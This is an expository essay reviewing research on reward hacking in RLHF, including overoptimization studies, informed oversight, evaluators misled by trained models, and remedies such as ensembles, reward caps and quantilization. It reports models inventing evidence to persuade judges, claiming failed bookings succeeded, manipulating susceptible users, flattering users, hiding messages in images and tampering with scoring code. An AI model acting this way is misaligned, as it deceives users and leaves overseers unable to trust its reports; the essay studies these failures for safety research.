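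Other experiments found no clear fall in gold reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps against reward models of similar size, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold standard. They measured the share of the gain in predicted reward that was not matched by a gain in gold reward. If predicted reward rises by 2 and gold reward by 1, this share is 50%. By the end of training it was between 41% and 66%. In one run it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, but gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level. In all the main runs, gold reward ended at most a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak.

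Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the loss was indeed larger, though still small. Their result confirms that training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors, but the predicted harm was mostly absent under ordinary settings. This is close to what Gao and colleagues found, if the penalty works like stopping training near the peak.

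Where the errors occur matters as well as how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed how different distortions of the true reward affect training. When the distortion affects the highest-scoring outputs, the policy's win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other patterns that theorists have derived for methods that choose among finished outputs, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

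The KL divergence at which overoptimization begins also varies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output and trained policies of three sizes. At similar distances from the original model, the policy with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized, while those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not immediately collapsed. Gao and colleagues had found matching peaks for two policy sizes, but this less consistent result makes KL divergence a doubtful warning sign for an untested model.

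### Which errors a policy learns to exploit

Early researchers could not predict which loophole an agent would find. Wang and colleagues came closer by comparing two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both had learned from the same pool of comparisons, and each correctly predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons. Neither checked facts. On answers from before reinforcement learning, the Qwen reward model already scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama reward model showed no such preference on the Qwen policy's early answers. On that policy's answers after training, it scored invented details lower than deflection, such as explaining how to look something up.

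They then asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about studies, towns, prizes and other things that do not exist.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
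| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of policy. Both policies learned to invent details in nearly every case when trained with one reward model, and to avoid answering when trained with the other. The two reward models were equally accurate, so their accuracy alone gave no reason to expect opposite failures.

A further test distinguished errors that a reward model rewards from errors that it only fails to penalise. Both reward models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it adopted a wrong suggestion from the user, although the gold models gave much lower scores to answers that did. Agreement with wrong suggestions stayed close to its original level in all four combinations, because both kinds of answer earned about the same reward. Training amplified the errors for which the reward model scored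 the worse behaviour higher.

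## Misleading the person who judges

In the Atari experiments with frozen reward models, the reward model was wrong even though the labels were right. But if a reward model copies its evaluator perfectly, the policy may still learn to produce work that only looks good to the evaluator.

Suppose a language model answers hard questions and an evaluator approves or rejects each answer. Half the answers are right, and the evaluator approves 90% of those. Another 49% are clumsy mistakes, of which the evaluator approves 20%. The last 1% are wrong but very convincing, and the evaluator approves 95% of them. The reward equals the evaluator's chance of approving, so the reward model has no errors of its own. As before, training with the usual penalty gives each type of answer a share proportional to ρ·exp(r/β).

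| β | Share of answers that are right | Share of all answers approved | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 56% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 94% | 95% |

The evaluator judges the same way in every row. Light training removes the clumsy mistakes, so almost all the remaining ones are convincing. The share of wrong answers that people approve can therefore jump while the policy is getting much better. Heavy training then exploits the small difference between 90% and 95%, so approval rises slightly while most of the answers become wrong.

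An honest error is an evaluator's misjudgement of work that has not been adapted to the evaluator's weaknesses, like the 22% in the top row. An exploited error is one that training has made more common because it earns high ratings, which can happen even if the policy has no representation of an evaluator. Intended deception requires the policy to represent what the evaluator will believe and to choose its behaviour because that belief will be false. Such a policy is an opponent in the sense of adversarial Goodhart. Comparing outputs from before and after training can separate honest errors from exploited ones, but outputs alone rarely show whether a policy intended to deceive.

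### What the overseer doesn't know

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a problem he called informed oversight. He imagined an AI that has to draw a picture and copies an existing one with a few changes. If originality matters, this is bad work, but even an overseer much smarter than the AI may rate it highly, because detecting the copying may require comparing the drawing with every picture in existence, while the AI only had to look at one.

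Ratings can steer a system toward good work only if the overseer can assess the work at least as well as the system can. Christiano argued that being more intelligent than the system doesn't guarantee this, because the system has evidence that the overseer lacks, namely the computation that produced the work.

How much this matters depends on how often the overseer catches the fault. Suppose an original drawing gets a rating of 6 and a disguised copy of a masterpiece gets 8, or 0 if the overseer recognises it. Copying gets a higher average rating unless the overseer catches at least 25% of copies. If a recognised copy gets −10 instead, catching just over 11% is enough to make copying the worse choice. No penalty can deter copying if the overseer never recognises a copy.

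Christiano also wrote that a system might find an action that exploits the overseer's biases or blind spots. He hoped that such attacks could succeed only if the overseer didn't know how the system had arrived at the action, so that revealing the process would stop them. If a system copies a painting, for example, the process is easy to reveal when the system visibly attends to the painting while it draws, and much harder when it has memorised the painting in its network's parameters. Training the system to explain its work creates a conflict, because an informative explanation will sometimes lower the work's rating.

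Christiano's word "attack" suggests intent, but his argument also applies without it. Training may produce behavior that happens to fall in an evaluator's blind spot, even though the system's reasoning never involved the evaluator. Transparency would then help less than he hoped, because a full record of that reasoning would contain nothing suspicious.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues restated the problem the same year in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In one example, a system that is less intelligent than a person by many measures has to write original novels. It could plagiarise a novel and disguise the theft with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the match, though a person comparing the two books side by side would notice it. In a more extreme example, one system draws cats and another checks the drawings for hidden messages. The first system could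 hide a message in the lowest-order bits of the image, which are random in a drawing with no message. An encrypted message looks just as random to anyone without the private key, so a more intelligent checker would not help.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* also considers how training would affect the system in the cat example. If the overseer can't tell pictures with hidden messages from pictures without them, it has to give both the same score, so the system has no incentive either to include messages or to leave them out. Plagiarism is more dangerous because a copied masterpiece looks better than anything the system could draw by itself. A system learns to exploit an evaluator's ignorance only if the hidden fault makes its work look better.

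Intended deception appears elsewhere in the 2016 texts. Taylor and colleagues considered a learner that can represent its programmers' beliefs and desires. If it knows that they would repair a faulty objective, it has an incentive to hide the fault, because its current objective is unlikely to be achieved after the repair. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues suggested that developers might plant deliberate weaknesses as trip wires, but that a sufficiently capable agent could recognise them, leave them alone and do less obvious harm somewhere else. Both predictions assume a system that understands its overseers and plans around them, which the game-playing agents of 2016 did not do.

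### Rare inspections and hidden messes

In their section on oversight, Amodei and colleagues asked how to train a system well when careful judgement takes too much time or money to give often, a problem they called scalable oversight. Their cleaning robot, for example, has to learn from the user's quick impression instead of an inspection lasting hours. One approach they suggested was to let the agent see its true reward in only a small share of episodes while still judging it on all of them.

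"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested that a rare but reliable measure of approval might also encourage the agent to be open, because the agent would benefit from any easily obtained information about how a thorough inspection would turn out. Hiding a mess under the rug would make the user's reaction a worse guide to the true reward, so the paper predicted that the agent would avoid this.

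Whether the robot gains from hiding a mess depends on which judgements count as reward. If only thorough inspections count, and the robot can't predict when they will happen, it never gains from hiding a mess. Inspecting one episode in a thousand would slow learning but would not create a reason to cheat. If the user's quick impression also counts, the robot gains from hiding the mess whenever nobody inspects. Suppose that hiding saves effort worth 1 point, and that the robot loses L points if it is caught. With inspections in 2% of episodes, the robot gains on average from hiding as long as L is below 50.

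It also depends on the inspection finding the mess, so it doesn't cover the plagiarised drawing or the cat with a message hidden in it, where a long look at the finished work may reveal nothing. Taylor and colleagues made the same distinction between scalable oversight, which concerns feedback that takes a lot of time or money to collect, and informed oversight, which concerns systems that are complex and possibly deceptive, even if feedback is easy to collect.

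The hopeful prediction assumes some rare but reliable feedback, whereas ordinary RLHF treats every quick comparison as the truth and has no better measure. If a policy learns to hide its mistakes under RLHF, that supports the worry about quick ratings but doesn't test the claim about rare, reliable feedback. Researchers could test that claim by training two policies on the same task, one rewarded by quick ratings and the other only by occasional, random expert checks, and counting the hidden faults in both.

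### The robot hand

The first clear case in learning from human comparisons came in June 2017. Evaluators watched video of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand half a metre away and 10 centimetres to one side appears in the same place as an object one metre away and 20 centimetres to the same side.

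A year earlier, Taylor and colleagues had described a very similar case to illustrate a different problem. They imagined training a system to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a person to check whether it had. The system might make an object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the person are. This is closer to a specific forecast than anything in the discussions of oversight, because they described both the trick, arranging an appearance for a fixed viewpoint, and the condition under which it works.

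More evaluators would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same ambiguous picture, and a majority vote only removes errors that differ from person to person. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. This supports the diagnosis behind informed oversight, because the problem went away when the evaluators got the information they had been missing. But the researchers had to notice the problem and know what information was missing, which is fairly easy with a robot hand and much harder with a legal argument.

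OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", though nothing suggests they did so intentionally. The policy controlled a robot's joints and learned from a predicted rating, with no information about who was watching or what they believed. In the same post, OpenAI also warned about honest error by evaluators, since the algorithm performs only as well as their intuition about which behaviours look correct.

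### Copied sentences

In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarization experiments, evaluators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, either because copying kept the summaries accurate or because evaluators habitually looked for copying as a quick check. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The untrained model had been accurate when it happened to copy, so training could have reinforced copying even if evaluators cared only about accuracy.

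The best evidence about the evaluators comes from a method that involved no learning and simply copied the first three sentences of the text. Evaluators preferred these sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also preferred them to the trained model's summaries, by 55% to 45% for the posts and 60% to 40% for the articles. Nothing had adapted these sentences to the evaluators, so their preference for copied text existed before any policy exploited it.

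It is less certain that evaluators were wrong to prefer copied text. The experiment used only the first 500 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each text, but the human-written summaries covered the full original. If evaluators saw only the shortened version, some of those summaries would have seemed to contain invented facts, and under the instructions a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text. Accuracy also confounds the comparison with another model, which learned first from written summaries and then from human comparisons. Evaluators preferred the copying model to this one 80% of the time for posts and 74% for articles. The second model copied far less, but only 11 of 30 post summaries and 20 of 30 article summaries from it were accurate. A fairer test would offer evaluators an accurate copy and an equally accurate paraphrase. If they still chose the copy nearly every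 time, a habit of favoring copied text would be the better explanation.

The researchers had independent evidence that the evaluators applied a different standard from theirs. When choosing the best of four summaries, two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the paid evaluators less than half the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers blamed part of the problem on collecting feedback during training, because a careless evaluator's choices might already have trained the reward model by the time that person was identified.

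Training for style was easier. With 5,000 comparisons, the trained model's story continuations beat the untrained model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. A reader judging whether a passage is cheerful has all the evidence on the page, and the reader's impression is nearly the goal itself. The judgement gap is therefore small, and the warnings about misled evaluators give little reason to expect much trouble here.

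### Whether judging is easier than doing

The agenda of Leike and colleagues rests partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The backflip supports this assumption, because people who could never work out the joint movements recognised a backflip at a glance. The backflip trained on less than an hour of human judgements was also more elegant than the one trained with a reward function that OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing by hand.

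Arbital gives cases where the assumption fails. In one, a system solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many possible solutions and shows the overseer only some of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions probably won't match the system's, so it can't easily tell whether the numbers it sees belong to a valid solution. A comment under the entry says that the system can settle this by showing the rest of the numbers, but that it can't do the same for the cat picture. Revealing a hidden message would prove that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture has no hidden message. The comment adds that realistic tasks have many arguments on both sides, which leaves the question of how to get the system to reveal the unfavourable ones.

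Leike and colleagues assumed that judging an answer is easier than producing one, except in tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer amounts to answering the question. They expected the assumption to hold for these tasks too if the system also had to explain its answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. For harder tasks they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which other trained systems help the evaluator.

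But even where judging is generally easier than doing, training presents the evaluator with atypical cases. In the example at the start of this section, the evaluator judges 84% of the model's answers correctly before training and only 26% after heavy training, although the evaluator has not become any worse at judging. RLHF therefore needs a stronger assumption, which is that evaluators can, in the time available, tell good work from the most convincing bad work the policy can find.

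### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

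For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

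| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments, so the rise in approval seems to come mostly from exploiting evaluators' errors. The last column alone would be weak evidence of this, because light training in the invented example also made the remaining errors more convincing. On the questions, evaluators would have been wrong about half the time if they had tossed a coin. Training the model on judgements of similar answers made them do worse than that.

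The arguments that came with the answers did not keep the evaluators from being misled, contrary to what Leike and colleagues would have hoped. Before training, the model often defended one choice at the start of its argument and the other by the end. After training, it stuck to its choice, selected quotations that supported it, and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

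The time limit explains part of this. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. The correct answers in the dataset came from several people working without a limit, so people could judge these answers, but they needed more than three minutes. Wen and colleagues note that the Chatbot Arena votes used to train one of the reward models often come from untrained users who spend even less time, about a minute.

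On the programming task, some wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied more on their tests. One of its programs fooled evaluators despite passing only 26.8% of the dataset's full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% and didn't fool them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors.

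Wen and colleagues identified the cause more directly with a control experiment that rewarded true correctness instead. The models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This fits the account in which training amplifies errors in the reward. It also gives some support to Amodei and colleagues' hope that a reliable signal would discourage hiding faults, although here the signal was available throughout training, not just occasionally.

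Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it. The term doesn't settle whether the model did. They tested their models with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. Perhaps these models had no internal representation of misleading anyone, or had one that the detector could not find.

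A later review of the study's code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reports that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may account for a significant part of the findings. The reviewers corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They still consider it clearly true that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

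The study still measures how people respond to certain outputs, and those outputs did mislead them. Its claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs is weaker. Even without any bugs, the programming reward was fairly different from ordinary RLHF, because it gave full marks to every program that passed two easy tests. The study is fair evidence that optimized text can mislead careful evaluators, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

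### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The robot hand worked because the evaluators saw only what the camera showed. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this situation mathematically. In the notation used earlier, W is how good the behaviour really is and J is how good the evaluator judges it to be. Split the judgement gap into an average overestimate O and an average underestimate U, so that

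J = W + O − U.

Training finds the policy with the highest J. If that policy has a lower W than the best available one, it must have a higher O or a lower U, or both, because nothing else in the equation could make up the difference.

Lang and colleagues give the example of a system that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose the best policy has a true value of 10, but its short log leaves the evaluator unsure, so the evaluator underestimates it by 3 and rates it 7. A policy that hides its error messages might have a true value of 6, but the evaluator overestimates it by 4 and rates it 10. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy that wastes effort on a very detailed log might have a true value of 8, and the evaluator rates it accurately. They call this overjustification. This policy deceives nobody, but it is rated higher than the best policy despite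 being worse.

The informed oversight texts focused on hidden faults and barely covered excessive proof. The exception is the comment under Arbital's entry, which warned that if the reward also depends on how much information the overseer receives, training will favour actions because they provide more information. Lang and colleagues' theorem shows that a loss must take the form of hidden faults or excessive proof, but not how large it will be. The theorem assumes that evaluators hold consistent beliefs about what they can't see and that training finds the policy they would rate highest.

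Users who rate a conversation as it happens also see only part of the outcome. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In a booking task, the model learned to tell users that it had made their booking when the attempt had failed. The users gave their ratings before they could find out. The 2016 argument about the robot that hides a mess under the rug applies directly here. Collecting ratings after the journey would have removed the advantage of the false claim.

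In another of their experiments, only 2% of users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so a spot check on typical users would find nothing wrong. Unlike the robot hand's policy, this one had to distinguish between evaluators, but that does not show intent, because training can link a cue to a response without any plan. The users were simulated, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward manipulation.

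### Whether anyone predicted flattery

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. None of the early texts discussed here names it. In their examples, the system conceals a fault in its work, such as a drawing it copied, a mess it left or an object it only appeared to grasp. A sycophantic model may conceal nothing and still be rewarded, because people like it when a model agrees with an opinion they have stated or praises a poem they have written.

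Of these texts, Amodei and colleagues' comes closest to predicting flattery, with its remark that a trainer might rely on whether the user seems happy. A system can make someone seem happy by flattering them, but the example is about an office that looks clean. Christiano's phrase about exploiting an overseer's biases is broad enough to cover any bias, so it deserves little credit as a forecast of flattery.

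In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), Fogg and Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised some of them. Those who knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance still enjoyed the game more and thought better of the computer than those who received no praise. Anyone who combined that result with the idea of training on ratings could have predicted sycophancy. A likely reason nobody did is that the early experiments gave sycophancy no opportunity to arise. Evaluators in 2017 watched clips of robots and games, and those in 2019 compared passages of text. Unlike an assistant that talks to its evaluators, these systems never addressed them and had no information about their opinions.

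Later evidence supports the mechanism, with qualifications. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answers people chose in existing comparison data. But *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) had found that large models repeated users' views back to them even before RLHF, presumably because people who write on the internet often agree with each other, and that RLHF did not remove the habit. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, training left agreement with wrong suggestions about where it started, which is further evidence that sycophancy does not automatically grow. It grows if the particular evaluators, or the reward model trained on their judgments, score agreement above a correct answer.

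OpenAI met that condition by accident in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

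Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because automated evaluations looked good and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. The trial measured the same kind of approval that the new reward was training the model to get.

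## The remedies the authors expected to work

A proposed remedy is also a prediction that a certain failure will shrink if developers do a certain thing. Remedies are easier to test than most warnings because a researcher can train one policy with the remedy and one without it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed ten approaches to reward hacking. They thought these could reduce the problem but that solving it completely would be very difficult. In 2018, Leike and colleagues matched ten approaches of their own to the challenges each might ease, and said that only more research would show which were fruitful.

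### Fixing the reward in advance or correcting it during training

Reward pretraining, one of the remedies Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016, means training the reward function in advance and then leaving it unchanged. They suggested it for cases where an agent can influence its own reward, for example by influencing the feedback. If new judgements don't affect the reward, the agent gains nothing by coercing or misleading the person who gives them. They acknowledged that developers could not improve the reward later, and that this might create other weaknesses.

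Pretraining the reward model protects the feedback from tampering but leaves the reward model open to gaming. In the Atari experiments of 2018, agents trained against finished reward models exploited errors that people could no longer correct. Pretraining also does little to protect the system around the reward model, since a policy that can overwrite the memory holding its reward can do so whether or not the reward model changes.

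Leike and colleagues recommended online feedback, in which users keep judging the agent's current behaviour. They expected these users to notice attempts to exploit the reward model and mark them down. The evidence came from Ibarz and colleagues, who found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback and concluded that online feedback was effective in preventing it in Atari games.

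Evaluators can mark down an exploit only after it appears in the clips they compare, so correction is delayed. If each round shows them 150 pairs, or 300 clips, an exploit that occurs in one clip in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing. Once it has spread to one clip in 20, about 15 of the clips will contain it, and the next version of the reward model can learn to score it low. Performance suffers in the meantime. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

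Most of the labels Ibarz and colleagues used came from a program that knew the true score, so an exploit that lowered the score reliably lost its comparisons. Human evaluators were less dependable and preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless, even though those runs had online feedback throughout. New judgements can correct the reward model's errors about what the evaluator wants, but they also pass on the evaluator's own mistakes.

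Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline feedback on language tasks, using 60,000 human labels for each kind in summarization. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy with online feedback 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for the posts). On style tasks, with 5,000 labels, the two did equally well. Training runs varied a good deal and the researchers could not afford to repeat them, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The evaluators also came from the same pool as the training labelers. These labelers had rewarded copied sentences throughout, so more of their feedback could not have discouraged copying.

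Ziegler and colleagues' plan to collect labels in batches is a compromise between the two remedies. The reward model stays fixed while each batch is collected, which makes careless evaluators easier to catch, and developers can repair it between batches.

Leike and colleagues hoped that agents could reduce the work of labeling by asking for feedback where the reward model was unsure. Christiano and colleagues had already tried this in 2017, choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed. When Ibarz and colleagues tested the same idea, it did no better than choosing clips at random, and it slowed the updates to the reward model.

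### Combining several rewards

Amodei and colleagues also suggested combining several rewards by taking their average, minimum or some quantile, so that a policy would have to fool all or most of them at once. They warned that some bad behaviours might affect every reward in the same way. If each of five reward models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad answer, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But if a shared flaw makes them all overrate the same 2% of bad answers, adding more models with that flaw won't bring the rate below 2%.

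Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic test on language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a reward model of 7 billion parameters standing in for people, and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Five smaller reward models learned from identical data. They differed only in the random numbers that set their final layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

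combined score = mean − λ × variance.

Suppose the five models score an overrated answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a sound answer 1.5. The overrated answer has a higher average (2 against 1.5) but a lower minimum (1 against 1.5). Its variance is 4, so with λ at 0.5 it also scores lower on the third measure, the average minus λ times the variance (0 against 1.5).

The experiment's results largely matched this example. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using either cautious measure led to no overoptimization, while using the plain average led to some if the labels were noisy. Final performance was up to about 75% better than with a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious measures reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated the rest without noticeably hurting performance. Without the cautious measures,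 the penalty had to be 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimization, and performance dropped considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

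This diversity helped. A larger reward model judged how often the selected summaries beat the original policy's:

| Reward used to select the best summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five built on the same pretrained network | 87.3% |
| Average of five built on different pretrained networks | 90% |

Under reinforcement learning, even the more diverse groups could be gamed. In the training data for an assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the group, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five models gave these changes high scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

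The two studies differ partly because of their labels. Coste and colleagues added errors at random, whereas people make systematic ones. In the summarization data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and every reward model learned this. The labels can't explain the lists, though. Eisenstein and colleagues' more general explanation is that models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all be wrong together about cases far from their training data, which is where optimization takes the policy. Leike and colleagues made a similar point in 2018. They called ensembles a very strong baseline but thought existing methods of estimating uncertainty were not good enough for unfamiliar inputs.

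Later results have mostly been discouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models jointly judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it still kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested Coste and colleagues' disagreement penalty with three reward models on summaries. The penalty had a win rate of about 6%, compared with 60% for the paper's own method, and larger reward models did not help. The gap may be overstated, since researchers have an interest in their own method looking good. Still, the acknowledged risk of shared errors has turned out to be the main limit on this remedy.

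### Capping the reward

Capping the reward removes the incentive to pursue extremely high scores. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, a policy gains 10 points on average by devoting 1% of its outputs to reward errors of 1,000 or more. With a cap of 5, the same strategy gains only 0.05.

Amodei and colleagues said that capping the reward would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because a robot that sees no mess gets the same score as one in a clean office. They added that developers might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each step. An agent that earns at most 1 point per step can still collect 1,000 points by repeating a trick 1,000 times.

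Choosing the level of the cap is difficult even when there is only one step. In the earlier example, three answers have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first 0.54 and the rare third one 0.64. A cap at 0.54 gives these two answers the same reward, which raises the average true quality after heavy training (β = 0.01) from 0.40 without a cap to 0.88. With a cap at 0.60, the third answer still gets a higher reward than the first, and the average is only 0.43. To set the cap correctly, the developer has to know the reward model's score for the best honest answer.

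Pass-or-fail tests are a kind of capped reward, and they did not stop o3 from tampering with the scoring function in METR's programming-contest problems.

### Searching for the reward model's errors

Amodei and colleagues described ordinary training as one-sided, because the agent searches for mistakes in the reward function and the reward function can't change in response. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for situations that the agent being trained rates highly but a person rates low. They thought the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some subtle sense, than the agent it checks.

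Leike and colleagues proposed a simpler version, in which developers train agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, much as companies hire red teams to attack their own computer systems. A person reviews each failure and adds it to the training data. They worried that the extra examples might make the amount of data needed impractical. It was also unclear how to define an adversarial input in general.

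Online feedback already does some of what a dedicated attacker would do, as Ibarz and colleagues pointed out. The policy finds an exploit, the evaluator labels it, and the reward model learns from the label. A dedicated attacker could find exploits before the policy did, but correcting them would still depend on the evaluator. If the attacker finds an answer that the reward model scores too highly and that also fools the evaluator, the evaluator approves it, and the new label reinforces the error.

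### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The remedies above try to improve the reward. Another approach is to accept that the reward has errors and limit how far the policy optimizes it. If the reward model is reliable mainly on familiar behaviour, keeping the policy near that behaviour should avoid the worst cases of extremal Goodhart.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015, chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best. The designer first picks a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy and draws at random from the top 10%, keeping their relative probabilities.

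A 0.1-quantilizer limits how much damage a mistaken proxy can do. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected loss is at most ten times as high. Suppose a person would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, and it loses 5,000 points, for an expected loss of 0.5. If the proxy ranks that action first, a maximizer takes it every time and loses 5,000. The 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in 1,000 decisions, for an expected loss of 5. In general, a q-quantilizer's expected loss is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

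Taylor admitted that much depends on the base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound compounds if an agent quantilizes each decision separately. If a disaster takes five steps, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution, a person completes all five once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that is ten times as likely to take each step completes them once in 100,000 attempts.

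Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot got proxy reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop forward without falling. An agent that maximized the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. They did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks, which is consistent with Taylor's argument.

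Quantilizers had a much weaker advantage over plain imitation of all the demonstrations. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the true reward can exceed the proxy. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated the ideal quantilizer, which may also have reduced their performance.

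Picking the best of n answers gives a similar guarantee. An answer can be picked only if it is among the n, so this method can raise its probability at most n-fold. With 256 samples, an answer that the model gives once in a million attempts can be picked at most about once in 3,900.

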